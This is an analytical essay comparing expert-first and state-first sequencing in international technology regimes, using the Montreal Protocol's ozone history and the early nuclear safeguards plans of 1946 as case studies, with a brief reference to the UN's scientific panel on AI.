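# Expert-first and state-first sequencing in international technology regimes

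## What expert-first and state-first mean, and how to judge the rules

An international technology regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies through which states and others govern one matter across borders, such as the accounting of nuclear material or the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A regime is broader than a treaty. In a survey of research on environmental regimes, Levy, Young and Zürn include informal principles and norms as well as specific rules, though nearly all the regimes they have in mind contain at least one formal agreement among states.

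In an expert-first regime, scientists, engineers or other specialists define the problem and draft options or rules before governments open formal negotiations. In a state-first regime, governments negotiate the aim and the basic commitments before any expert body has drafted options, and specialists work out the details later. Does either order tend to produce rules that last and fit the technology, or does something else, such as the difficulty of the problem, explain why some regimes do well?

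The order may matter because early choices are hard to undo. If specialists draft first, they can reject unworkable proposals before any government has staked its prestige on them. If governments settle the aim first, they know what they have agreed to and have a reason to defend it at home. The typical failure of an expert-first process is a sound draft that no important government will sign, while that of a state-first process is a signed pledge that nobody knows how to verify.

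The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence. In 2025 the United Nations set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to report every year on the technology's risks, opportunities and impacts. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) notes that people often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988.

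### Four stages, and what "first" means

Building a regime involves roughly four kinds of work:

1. **Defining the problem.** Someone decides what is going wrong, what causes it, and which activities the rules should cover.
2. **Drafting options or text.** This can be anything from a list of policy choices to a technical annex ready for signature.
3. **Binding commitment.** Governments accept obligations, usually by signing and ratifying a treaty.
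4. **Operating and revising the rules.** Inspectors inspect, members report, and somebody notices when a rule no longer works.

A regime may return to earlier steps or go through the whole list several times, but the list still gives a usable test. The test is who had defined the problem and drafted the options by the day government delegates first met with instructions to agree on a text. Who signed the treaty doesn't help establish the order, because governments sign almost every treaty. Who handles day-to-day operation helps little, because a standing expert body (one that keeps working after the rules are agreed and advises on revisions) can serve a regime of either origin.

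Many experts work for governments. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, describes the group behind the Bretton Woods monetary agreement as a mix of British and American economists and policy officials, all versed in Keynesian economics. Who set the experts' question is therefore a better guide to whether a process is expert-first or state-first than who employs them. A mandated expert body is a technical group that governments appoint and instruct. If the instructions already contain the political aim, the body's drafting is part of a state-first process, however eminent its members are.

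Trade in services comes close to a pure expert-first case. According to Cross's summary of research by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, governments did not at first talk about services as a kind of trade, and liberalising them looked risky. Specialists supplied the idea and persuaded governments to include services in the world trade talks. The specialists' influence declined after governments took up the idea.

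Most histories mix the two sequences, as climate change did. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a study of the IPCC's origins, traces the issue's political rise to a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, where 89 participants moved from calling for more research to calling for political action. Experts at follow-up workshops then proposed emission targets. But the US Department of Energy objected that government officials had had no part in Villach, and the United States proposed an intergovernmental body instead. Experts had defined the problem and drafted options, and governments then took back control of the assessment before bargaining over a treaty. For mixed cases like this, recording who did each kind of work is more informative than choosing either label.

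### Why governments listen to experts

The standard account of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share four things:

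- values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what a given policy would do to it;
- notions of validity, meaning common criteria for weighing evidence;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain.

A group must meet all four criteria to count as an epistemic community. Haas writes that economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians within it may form an epistemic community. An interest group can share values and a policy aim but still lack the causal knowledge. Haas adds a test that is hard to apply in practice. If anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would not.

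Haas argues that governments defer to such people because they face two sorts of uncertainty. Whether states reach their goals depends on one another's choices, and they can only partly estimate the many consequences of their actions. Raw data do not help much in either situation. Officials lack an interpretation, meaning a description of how some physical or social process works and what would happen if they interfered with it. Uncertainty also weakens the usual guides to political behaviour. Leaders who do not understand an issue cannot easily tell who their allies are or which strategy would keep them in power, and established procedures may stop working. They often do not notice how little they know until there is a crisis.

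From there, experts gain influence in several ways. They explain cause and effect, which helps a government work out who would win and lose. They show how one issue affects another, and this may change what a state sees as its own interest, a stronger effect than supplying facts for a goal it already had. They also propose policies and, just as important, rule some out. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power." Experts also take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. A government they have persuaded may persuade others, and the cooperation can then outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

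This is a theory about influence. Haas says he is concerned with the political effect of advice, not whether it is correct; experts who agree can still be wrong. The theory therefore does not guarantee that expert-first rules will be technically good, so their quality has to be checked separately in each case.

Haas also makes fairly modest claims about how much influence experts have. Politicians expect to stay in control when they delegate. Where the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. Haas concludes from John Ikenberry's study of Bretton Woods, in the same special issue, that experts could agree only in areas away from intense political activity.

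### Knowledge and power shape each other

The main objection to Haas is that he separates experts from policymakers too sharply. Karen Litfin, who studied the ozone negotiations, found that many scientists were reluctant to make policy judgements. According to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, she gave the leading role to "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who translate and frame research for policymakers. Once scientists publish a finding, anyone can use it for any purpose. If Litfin is right, some histories that look expert-first are really broker-first, and the people to study are those who summarised the research for policymakers.

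Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, goes further in *States of Knowledge* (2004). She uses "co-production" for the idea that the ways people know and represent the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. Scientific knowledge contains social norms and institutions, which in turn depend on knowledge. On this view, the experts never had the problem to themselves, because political and legal habits had already shaped what they looked for and what they counted as harm.

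Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* contrasts this with what he calls the linear model, in which researchers first get the science right and good policy follows. He points out that scientists in a public controversy cannot avoid questions such as who bears the burden of proof, or how much evidence of damage is enough. These are questions of value that measurement cannot settle. Experts writing a draft still have to answer them, at least implicitly.

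Other critics attack the mechanism. Cross reports that David Toke and Ronald Krebs complain that researchers take experts' access to decision makers for granted and overstate their influence. Krebs also suspects that some experts are pursuing their careers or their countries' strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts end up bargaining and building coalitions like everyone else. This last point matters most for sequencing because it offers a different reason why going first might help. Experts who start early could win simply because they had more time to organise.

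All this refutes any claim that an expert draft is free of politics. It does much less to weaken the distinction between the two orders, since the date of a draft, the names on it and the delegates' instructions are matters of record. Haas concedes that social conditions influence technical advice, but he denies that every discipline carries the same bias or that the bias must be permanent. He thinks informed study can reduce the distortions over time. One can look up whether that happens in a given regime.

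### The case for starting with states

The argument for state-first begins with consent. In most areas only governments can bind a country, change its laws, or let foreign inspectors into its factories, and they may not feel obliged to carry out a rule they did not shape. Velasco and colleagues give the example of the international assessment of agricultural knowledge that ran from 2005 to 2008. More than 400 experts took part, and their reports favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the final assessment despite its rigour.

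Legitimacy is a separate matter. Haas himself notes the worry that handing decisions to a specialist elite narrows the public's access to power and can produce bad decisions, because specialists in one field neglect other disciplines or the social ends the decision is meant to serve. Governments represent their publics imperfectly, and some barely do at all, but a self-appointed expert committee has no mandate.

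A government that will one day face inspections or penalties also wants to know beforehand who decides whether it has broken the rules. This is a political question, so if experts settle it in a technical annex, governments will probably reopen it.

State control has drawbacks. All 195 member governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This secures the governments' political support, but Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that it slows the work and may soften what the summaries emphasise. Haas is more critical and sees the IPCC as an attempt by governments to regain control over scientists who had pushed climate change up the agenda too fast.

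One compromise is for governments to found the expert body but give it no role in setting rules. The UN General Assembly did this in 1955 with its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. The committee evaluates sources of radiation and their effects but sets no standards, and regulatory bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency draw on its findings. Velasco and colleagues conclude that separating assessment from regulation consistently makes experts more credible. The committee's seven decades of work fit that conclusion, but a handful of long-lived panels is weak evidence that the effect is consistent.

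### Durability and technical competence

Two measures are essential for comparing regimes without favouring either order from the start. Durability is whether rules stay in force, keep their members, and survive shocks and revision. Technical competence is whether rules fit the technology, detect what they are meant to detect, and change when someone shows them to be wrong. Any indicator of durability or technical competence can be misleading.

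| Indicator | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Durability: years in force | Survival through crises and changes of government | A treaty that asks for little can live for decades |
| Durability: membership | Whether the states that hold the technology belong | A long list of members can hide one crucial absence |
| Durability: withdrawals | Who left, and whether others followed | A state can stay in and stop complying |
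| Durability: amendments | Whether members can tighten or adapt the rules | No amendments can mean good drafting or deadlock |
| Competence: fit | Whether the rules cover the materials and activities that cause the harm | A good fit decays as the technology changes |
| Competence: detection record | Violations caught, violations missed, false alarms | A clean record can mean compliance or blindness |
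| Competence: correction of errors | The time between evidence of a fault and a changed rule | Frequent changes can reflect lobbying |

Young (2010), in *Institutional Dynamics*, observes that some environmental regimes start strong and decline, while others are ineffective at first and succeed later, so a judgement made after five years may not hold after thirty. It also helps to know what pressures a regime has withstood. Young (1982) traced pressure for change to contradictions within the regime, shifts in the underlying structure of power, and outside forces. He also distinguished negotiated regimes from those that arise spontaneously and those that are imposed. An imposed regime may last only as long as the power behind it, so its years in force are weak evidence of how well it was drafted.

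A regime can score high on one of the two measures and low on the other. A treaty may keep all its members while cheating goes unnoticed, or have an excellent monitoring system but never enter into force. A high score on both doesn't prove that a regime solved its problem, since markets or new inventions may have solved it instead.

### Experts may simply get the easy problems

Even if expert-first regimes score better, it could be quite wrong to conclude that experts should go first.

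Cross collects findings on when epistemic communities persuade. They do better when they try to shape the initial debate rather than the final decision, when respected quantitative data exist, when the issue concerns natural rather than social systems, and when their aims fit the norms of existing institutions. Several of these conditions would make an agreement easier under any procedure. If governments let experts go first when the stakes are low and the measurements are clear, but keep the dangerous subjects to themselves, expert-first regimes will look good whatever the experts contribute. This is a selection problem, because the same feature of the issue influences both who goes first and whether the regime succeeds.

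Invented numbers show how large the illusion can be. Take twenty regimes, ten on easy problems and ten on hard ones. Let easy problems end in good rules 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, no matter who starts. Now let experts start eight of the easy cases and two of the hard ones, and let governments start the rest. The expected number of successes is

- expert-first: 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 out of 10;
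- state-first: 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2 out of 10.

Experts seem to double the success rate, although the order has no effect at all in this example.

The bias can also run the other way. Haas says governments look for experts when a problem is new and confusing or when earlier policies have failed. If so, experts get some of the hardest cases, and a raw comparison would make them look less useful than they are. Nobody can tell in advance which bias is larger. Comparing problems of similar difficulty helps. So does Haas's suggestion to compare countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and to look at the years before and after.

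Failed talks are harder to deal with because they leave no rules to score. Haas mentions efforts to coordinate policy on international commodities, where new knowledge produced a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the efforts collapsed. A list of existing regimes leaves that episode out, even though the experts may have given governments the right advice.

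## The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, destroy that ozone. Governments responded with two treaties, the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the protocol has become the standard example of scientists leading states to an agreement. Researchers certainly discovered the danger, but whether they reached a consensus before governments acted, as the usual account holds, depends on what exactly they had agreed about and by when.

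### Science and bargaining, 1974 to 1988

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the CFC hypothesis in June 1974. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), by the chief US negotiator, describes the discovery as an accident of curiosity. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had just worked out, while studying emissions from NASA rockets, that chlorine at that height would set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone. The chlorine survives each round, so a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so the losses would continue long after production stopped.

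The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened experts in Washington in March 1977. They adopted a World Plan of Action, which mainly divided up research tasks, and set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to review the results. The committee assessed the science but did not address controls. Some governments acted on their own. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1980 the European Community capped its production capacity and called for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols.

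In 1981 UNEP's governing council created a working group to negotiate a convention, and delegates first met in Stockholm in January 1982. Scientists had already defined the problem, but the options came from governments, and in the talks that followed each side proposed what it had already done at home. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden, wanted everyone to ban aerosols. The European Community wanted everyone to cap production capacity, which would cost its own producers little because they had capacity to spare. Because neither side gave way, the Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific obligations to later protocols. Its members promised to cooperate on research and exchange data, but did not agree to limit any chemicals.

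| Date | Science | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | |
| 1977 | UNEP's research plan and Coordinating Committee | |
| 1981–82 | | UNEP creates the negotiating group; first session |
| 1984 | Work starts on the assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | Toronto Group and European Community deadlocked |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British researchers report the Antarctic ozone hole | |
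| 1986 | *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* appears | Talks on a protocol open in December |
| April 1987 | Modellers compare control strategies for UNEP | Talks continue |
| September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the ozone hole | Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel confirms depletion | First ratifications under way |

Scientific work and negotiation overlapped most closely in 1987. In April UNEP had modellers from several countries model the same control strategies and compare the results, which strengthened the case for covering more than the two main CFCs. In September, while delegates in Montreal settled the last compromises, scientists were flying a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane through the ozone hole, a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They announced their first results about two weeks after the signing. The delegates therefore did not have the strongest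 evidence when they agreed to freeze and later halve consumption of five CFCs, and to freeze consumption of three halons (bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers).

Supporters of strict controls also had some procedural luck. In a footnote to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas explains that the European Community first formed its position in a committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers. Britain resisted strict controls, but when it had no seat on the committee, the committee could support tougher measures. Britain could still block them in the full council.

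### What scientists had agreed on

Benedick writes that the arguments for controlling CFCs "rested on unproven scientific theories", which seems to conflict with his claim that an accepted body of data and analysis was a prerequisite for the political deal.

The official estimates bear out the first claim. Between 1976 and 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued at roughly their current rate:

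| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The figures changed largely because laboratories kept remeasuring the speed of the chemical reactions. During the talks that led to the Vienna Convention, the official estimate of the danger was shrinking. According to Benedick, thirty years of records had also shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the few existing measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease.

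By 1986, scientists did agree on a conditional forecast. About 150 of them, of various nationalities, had worked for more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume assessment organised by two US agencies with UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and others. According to *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999), experts in 1985 could not yet tell CFC damage from natural variation, but they could say that if emissions kept growing, substantial ozone losses were likely within decades and recovery would take decades to centuries.

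This is consistent with the Academy's low figures, because the Academy had assumed roughly constant emissions. The projected harm depended heavily on how fast emissions grew. Haas cites projections in which CFC emissions growing by 2.5% a year did 90% more harm to public health than emissions growing by 1.2%. Chemists have no special knowledge of future demand for products such as refrigerators, so even the agreed forecast rested partly on an economic guess.

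Benedick's two claims are therefore compatible. Before the protocol talks opened in December 1986, scientists broadly agreed on what large emissions would do to the ozone layer. They did not agree that the damage had begun until March 1988, six months after the protocol was adopted. That month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group reviewing the ground and satellite records, reported small but significant ozone losses over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. It also tied CFCs and halons to the Antarctic hole.

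The panel's findings were also awkward for the modellers, whose models had predicted neither the ozone hole nor the extent of the losses elsewhere. Faith in the models may have slowed the discovery. The British team hesitated to publish readings that seemed implausible, and software for processing satellite data had set similar readings aside as probable errors. The 1987 limits proved far too weak. Scientists now calculated that the Antarctic loss would be permanent if atmospheric chlorine and bromine merely stabilised.

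### Who moved the governments

Haas treats the ozone case as the work of an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and like-minded policymakers in several countries. They gathered information, persuaded individuals and took control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. They did not have to convince everybody, because influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms had to decide.

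The British case shows how much experts' influence depends on access to policymakers. British researchers discovered the ozone hole, but Britain resisted strict controls throughout the negotiations. Benedick says the Community's position relied heavily on data and arguments from a few companies, among them Britain's ICI and France's Atochem. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans once found an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem letterhead. Scientific knowledge was available in London, but a producer on the delegation could easily have more influence on policy.

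In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin disputes the idea that agreed facts drove the policy. She argues that the people she calls knowledge brokers, several of them at the US Environmental Protection Agency, shifted the debate away from the predicted percentage of ozone loss, which could not be settled because it changed with every revision of the models. They talked instead about how much chlorine was building up in the stratosphere and how far emissions must fall to stop the increase. For the main CFCs, the required cut was roughly 85%, which made deep cuts look like a matter of simple arithmetic. Litfin also argues that the ozone hole influenced the talks, even though the negotiators formally set it aside, because it made precaution respectable.

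That last argument is hard to test because nobody knows what the delegates would have signed without the hole. Still, they agreed to halve consumption as a compromise between an American proposal for near-elimination and a European preference for little more than a freeze, not because the science required it.

Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives most of the credit to formal assessments. Individual findings had circulated for a decade with little effect on the negotiations, because each side could cite the ones that supported its position. A joint statement by most of the world's specialists narrowed what a delegate could plausibly claim. He gives at least as much weight to the technology assessments after 1987, in which engineers from the affected industries worked out where users could do without CFCs. If Parson is right, experts who start early but publish separately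 will achieve little.

Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts companies at the centre of its account, especially from 1988 to 1995. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to replace CFCs, so they depended on the chemical industry to tell them what was feasible. The firms that could invent substitutes therefore also influenced how fast and in what direction the rules could move, which Falkner calls "technological power".

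Contrary to a popular version of the industry account, DuPont did not already have a replacement for CFCs and want a treaty to create the market for it. It had a head start and good reason to expect that regulation would favour large firms, but no finished product. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. That year it endorsed an international cap on the growth of emissions, a much weaker measure than a phase-out. It committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. As late as 1988, the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading candidate for refrigeration, before 1993.

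Haas and Parson explain the timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs better than a purely commercial account does. Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and DuPont announced the decision on 24 March. The company's substitutes are unlikely to have improved much in those three weeks, whereas the evidence had changed completely.

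Commercial interests do more to explain what replaced CFCs. The 1987 protocol did not cover hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which harm ozone less than CFCs do, so producers rushed to expand their production. They also developed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but warm the climate. By 1988 scientists were warning that one of the main HCFCs might prove unacceptable, but according to Falkner, industry and government officials largely ignored such warnings. DuPont invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. In the early 1990s American and European negotiators nearly swapped roles. Most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs early, while the United States, which had pushed hardest for CFC cuts, was more cautious.

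### How the parties revise the rules

The negotiators at Montreal expected their first limits to need correction, so they wrote a procedure for it into the protocol:

1. **Appointing experts.** Under Article 6, the parties (the states that have joined) must review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review they convene expert panels and decide who sits on them and what they should examine.
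2. **Assessment.** The panels report within a year of being convened.
3. **Proposal.** Any party may propose a change. The secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
4. **Decision.** The parties accept, weaken or reject the proposal.
5. **Entry into force.** This depends on whether the change is an adjustment or an amendment.

The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels are mandated expert bodies that have become standing bodies. At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the parties to the protocol endorsed four panels, for science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels merged after 1990 into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

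The Scientific Assessment Panel works much like a very large journal review. In the timetable published by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for the panel's 2026 assessment, authors handed in second drafts in January, outside reviewers read them in late April, and every cited paper had to be accepted by a journal by 1 June. Participants at a week-long meeting in Geneva in July then reviewed the executive summary.

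TEAP is closer to practical decisions. Albritton and Kuijpers describe its committees as a mixture of industry, government and academic experts, with each committee covering a use such as refrigeration, foams or solvents. By 1999 TEAP had 23 members from 17 countries and had become a general advisory group because the parties kept sending it new questions. A refrigerator designer knows things about replacing CFCs that an atmospheric chemist does not, but may also work for a company with a stake in the answer.

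An **adjustment** changes the timetable or the size of the cuts for a chemical already on the list. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every party without ratification, including any that voted no, normally six months after formal notification. In practice the parties have preferred consensus, with a vote available as a threat.

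An **amendment** adds new chemicals or new kinds of obligation, and it binds only the states that ratify it. In London in 1990, the parties used an adjustment to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. They also used an amendment to add further chemicals and create the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' conversion. In Copenhagen in 1992, they used another adjustment to bring the CFC deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. By Benedick's count, the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to over 90.

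The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers HFCs, shows how long the slower route can take. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026, leaving 22 that had not done so ten years after its adoption. One justification for the slower route is that governments might never have accepted majority votes on tightening existing controls if those votes could also have added new chemicals.

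The panels cannot make governments follow their advice, and governments often don't follow it on funding. TEAP estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total is between 41% and 57% of the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaties, calls the package adequate.

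### Methyl bromide

The panels found methyl bromide the hardest substance to assess. Farmers inject the gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The oceans and other natural sources also emit it, so in the early 1990s scientists disagreed about how much of the gas in the air came from farming. Substitutes for it were also harder to judge than substitutes for refrigerants, because an alternative that works in one soil and climate may fail in another.

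The parties brought methyl bromide under control in 1992, and TEAP gained a committee on it in 1993. The committee included people close to the growers and fumigant makers as well as researchers who favoured a quick phase-out, and their estimates of how fast farmers could cut back differed widely. In 1997 the parties set 2005 as the end date for developed countries, with exemptions for "critical" uses. A government nominates a use for exemption, the committee judges whether a technically and economically feasible alternative exists, and the parties decide. The word "economically" caused much of the trouble, because whether a grower can afford a change depends on prices, competitors and how much loss is tolerable.

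The United States asked for large exemptions. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held the protocol's first extraordinary meeting in March 2004. There they allowed the United States about 35% of its 1991 consumption for 2005, the year ordinary use was supposed to end. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that concern for growers' markets had displaced precaution, and that governments used arguments about technical knowledge as a respectable way to defend those markets.

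Gareau's argument is persuasive for those years, but the exemptions shrank steadily over the following decade, so the dispute delayed the phase-out but did not prevent it. The panels worked best where someone in the industry also wanted a phase-out to be feasible. Methyl bromide is a useful comparison with CFCs because the treaty, the review procedure and the type of panel were the same, but growers had no close replacement, and no company as influential as DuPont stood to gain by selling them one.

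### Results by November 2026

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the protocol has members everywhere in the world. No other environmental treaty has a clearly better record of durability.

The ozone layer responds slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports the 2022 scientific assessment's finding that, if current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) provides the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year. Besides ozone and the controlled gases, the new assessment covers stratospheric aerosol injection, the idea of cooling the planet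 by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere.

The size of the ozone hole in a single season is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the latter's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expects recovery later this century. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were as abundant as at their 2000 peak.

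The rules also leave a gap by exempting chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. HFCs look better for now. Their worldwide production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

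The regime has an unusual advantage in detecting violations because scientists can check governments' reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

The same method has now revealed an unsolved problem with HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires producers' governments to have HFC-23 destroyed as far as practicable. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, calculate from atmospheric measurements that the world emitted about 14,200 tonnes in 2023. Official reports do not account for 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes of that.

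Measurements and reports had agreed well for two decades before the gap opened in 2015 and grew to about 15,000 tonnes a year within four or five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported destroying or reusing over 15,000 tonnes a year more than before. If they had, measured emissions should have dropped steeply, but they rose by 4,000 tonnes between 2014 and 2023. The coincidence suggests that somebody overstated the destruction, but Montzka and colleagues have not ruled out an unknown or underestimated source.

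The source region is known for only part of the unreported HFC-23. Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while the figure reported for the whole country was 900 tonnes. This difference accounts for roughly 40% of the global gap between measured and reported emissions. All the regional estimates together cover only 43% of world emissions. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States also report generating HFC-23, but there are no estimates from atmospheric measurements of their emissions for the years after 2019.

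More monitoring stations would help, but the network is getting smaller. In September 2026, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO warned that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing. When the parties met in Kigali that November, they discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but adopted no decision. Delegates acknowledged that the issue mattered but, according to the Ozone Secretariat, could not agree on points such as the operating arrangements for host countries. On HFC-23, they encouraged parties to share measurement data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for another report. The panel can keep refining its estimate of the gap, but it will struggle to identify who is responsible without instruments in the right places.

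## Nuclear safeguards

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Checking the uranium in a foreign storage vault requires the owner's consent to enter, whereas a monitoring station can detect HFC-23 from a foreign factory without permission. Experts did draft first in 1946, but their plan failed. Governments made the commitments behind the present system, and for the most part specialists worked out afterwards how to check them. Despite this history, people often cite safeguards as something experts designed and governments then adopted, because the rules are so technical.

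| Years | Who drafted | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Five consultants to the US State Department | A UN commission | Deadlock |
| 1954–57 | Diplomats from eight, then twelve governments | A conference of 81 states | The IAEA Statute |
| 1959–68 | Mainly the IAEA's staff and board | The board | Procedures for single reactors and plants |
| 1965–68 | Chiefly American and Soviet negotiators | The states that ratified | Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
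| 1970–71 | A committee of nearly 50 governments | The board | A model agreement covering all of a state's material |
| 1993–97 | IAEA staff and advisers, then a committee of governments | The board | The Model Additional Protocol |

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary, for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the science, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in less than two months.

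The consultants did not choose the aim. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism*, trace it to a declaration of November 1945 in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means." The consultants kept the aim but concluded that inspection could not carry the main load. They argued roughly as follows:

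1. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors until a late stage, so a state with a lawful industry is already close to a bomb.
2. Inspectors of such an industry would have to prove what its owners intended. The job would need a large force of first-rate scientists, who would not want to spend their careers as police.
3. An international Atomic Development Authority should therefore own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to plants that make bomb material. Nations could keep the safe activities, such as medical isotopes and small research reactors.
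4. Any nation caught running a dangerous activity of its own would then be in breach, whatever purpose it gave.
5. The authority would spread its plants among countries. If one state seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

The fourth step is clever because it requires judging what a country has built rather than why it built it. The report also made a technical mistake in suggesting that the authority could "denature" bomb material by mixing in other isotopes and then safely release it for national use. Dilution works for uranium, but no mixture reliably does the same for the plutonium that reactors produce. Within weeks, a group of Manhattan Project scientists issued a more cautious statement.

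President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Acheson disliked the addition because punishing a great power would mean war, regardless of the wording. Baruch addressed the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The Americans intended to keep their bombs until the controls worked. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then settle the controls.

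In September the commission's scientific and technical committee, which included a Soviet member, agreed unanimously that the available facts gave no reason to think control was technically unfeasible. The scientists' agreement did not lead to a political one. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report along American lines, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council.

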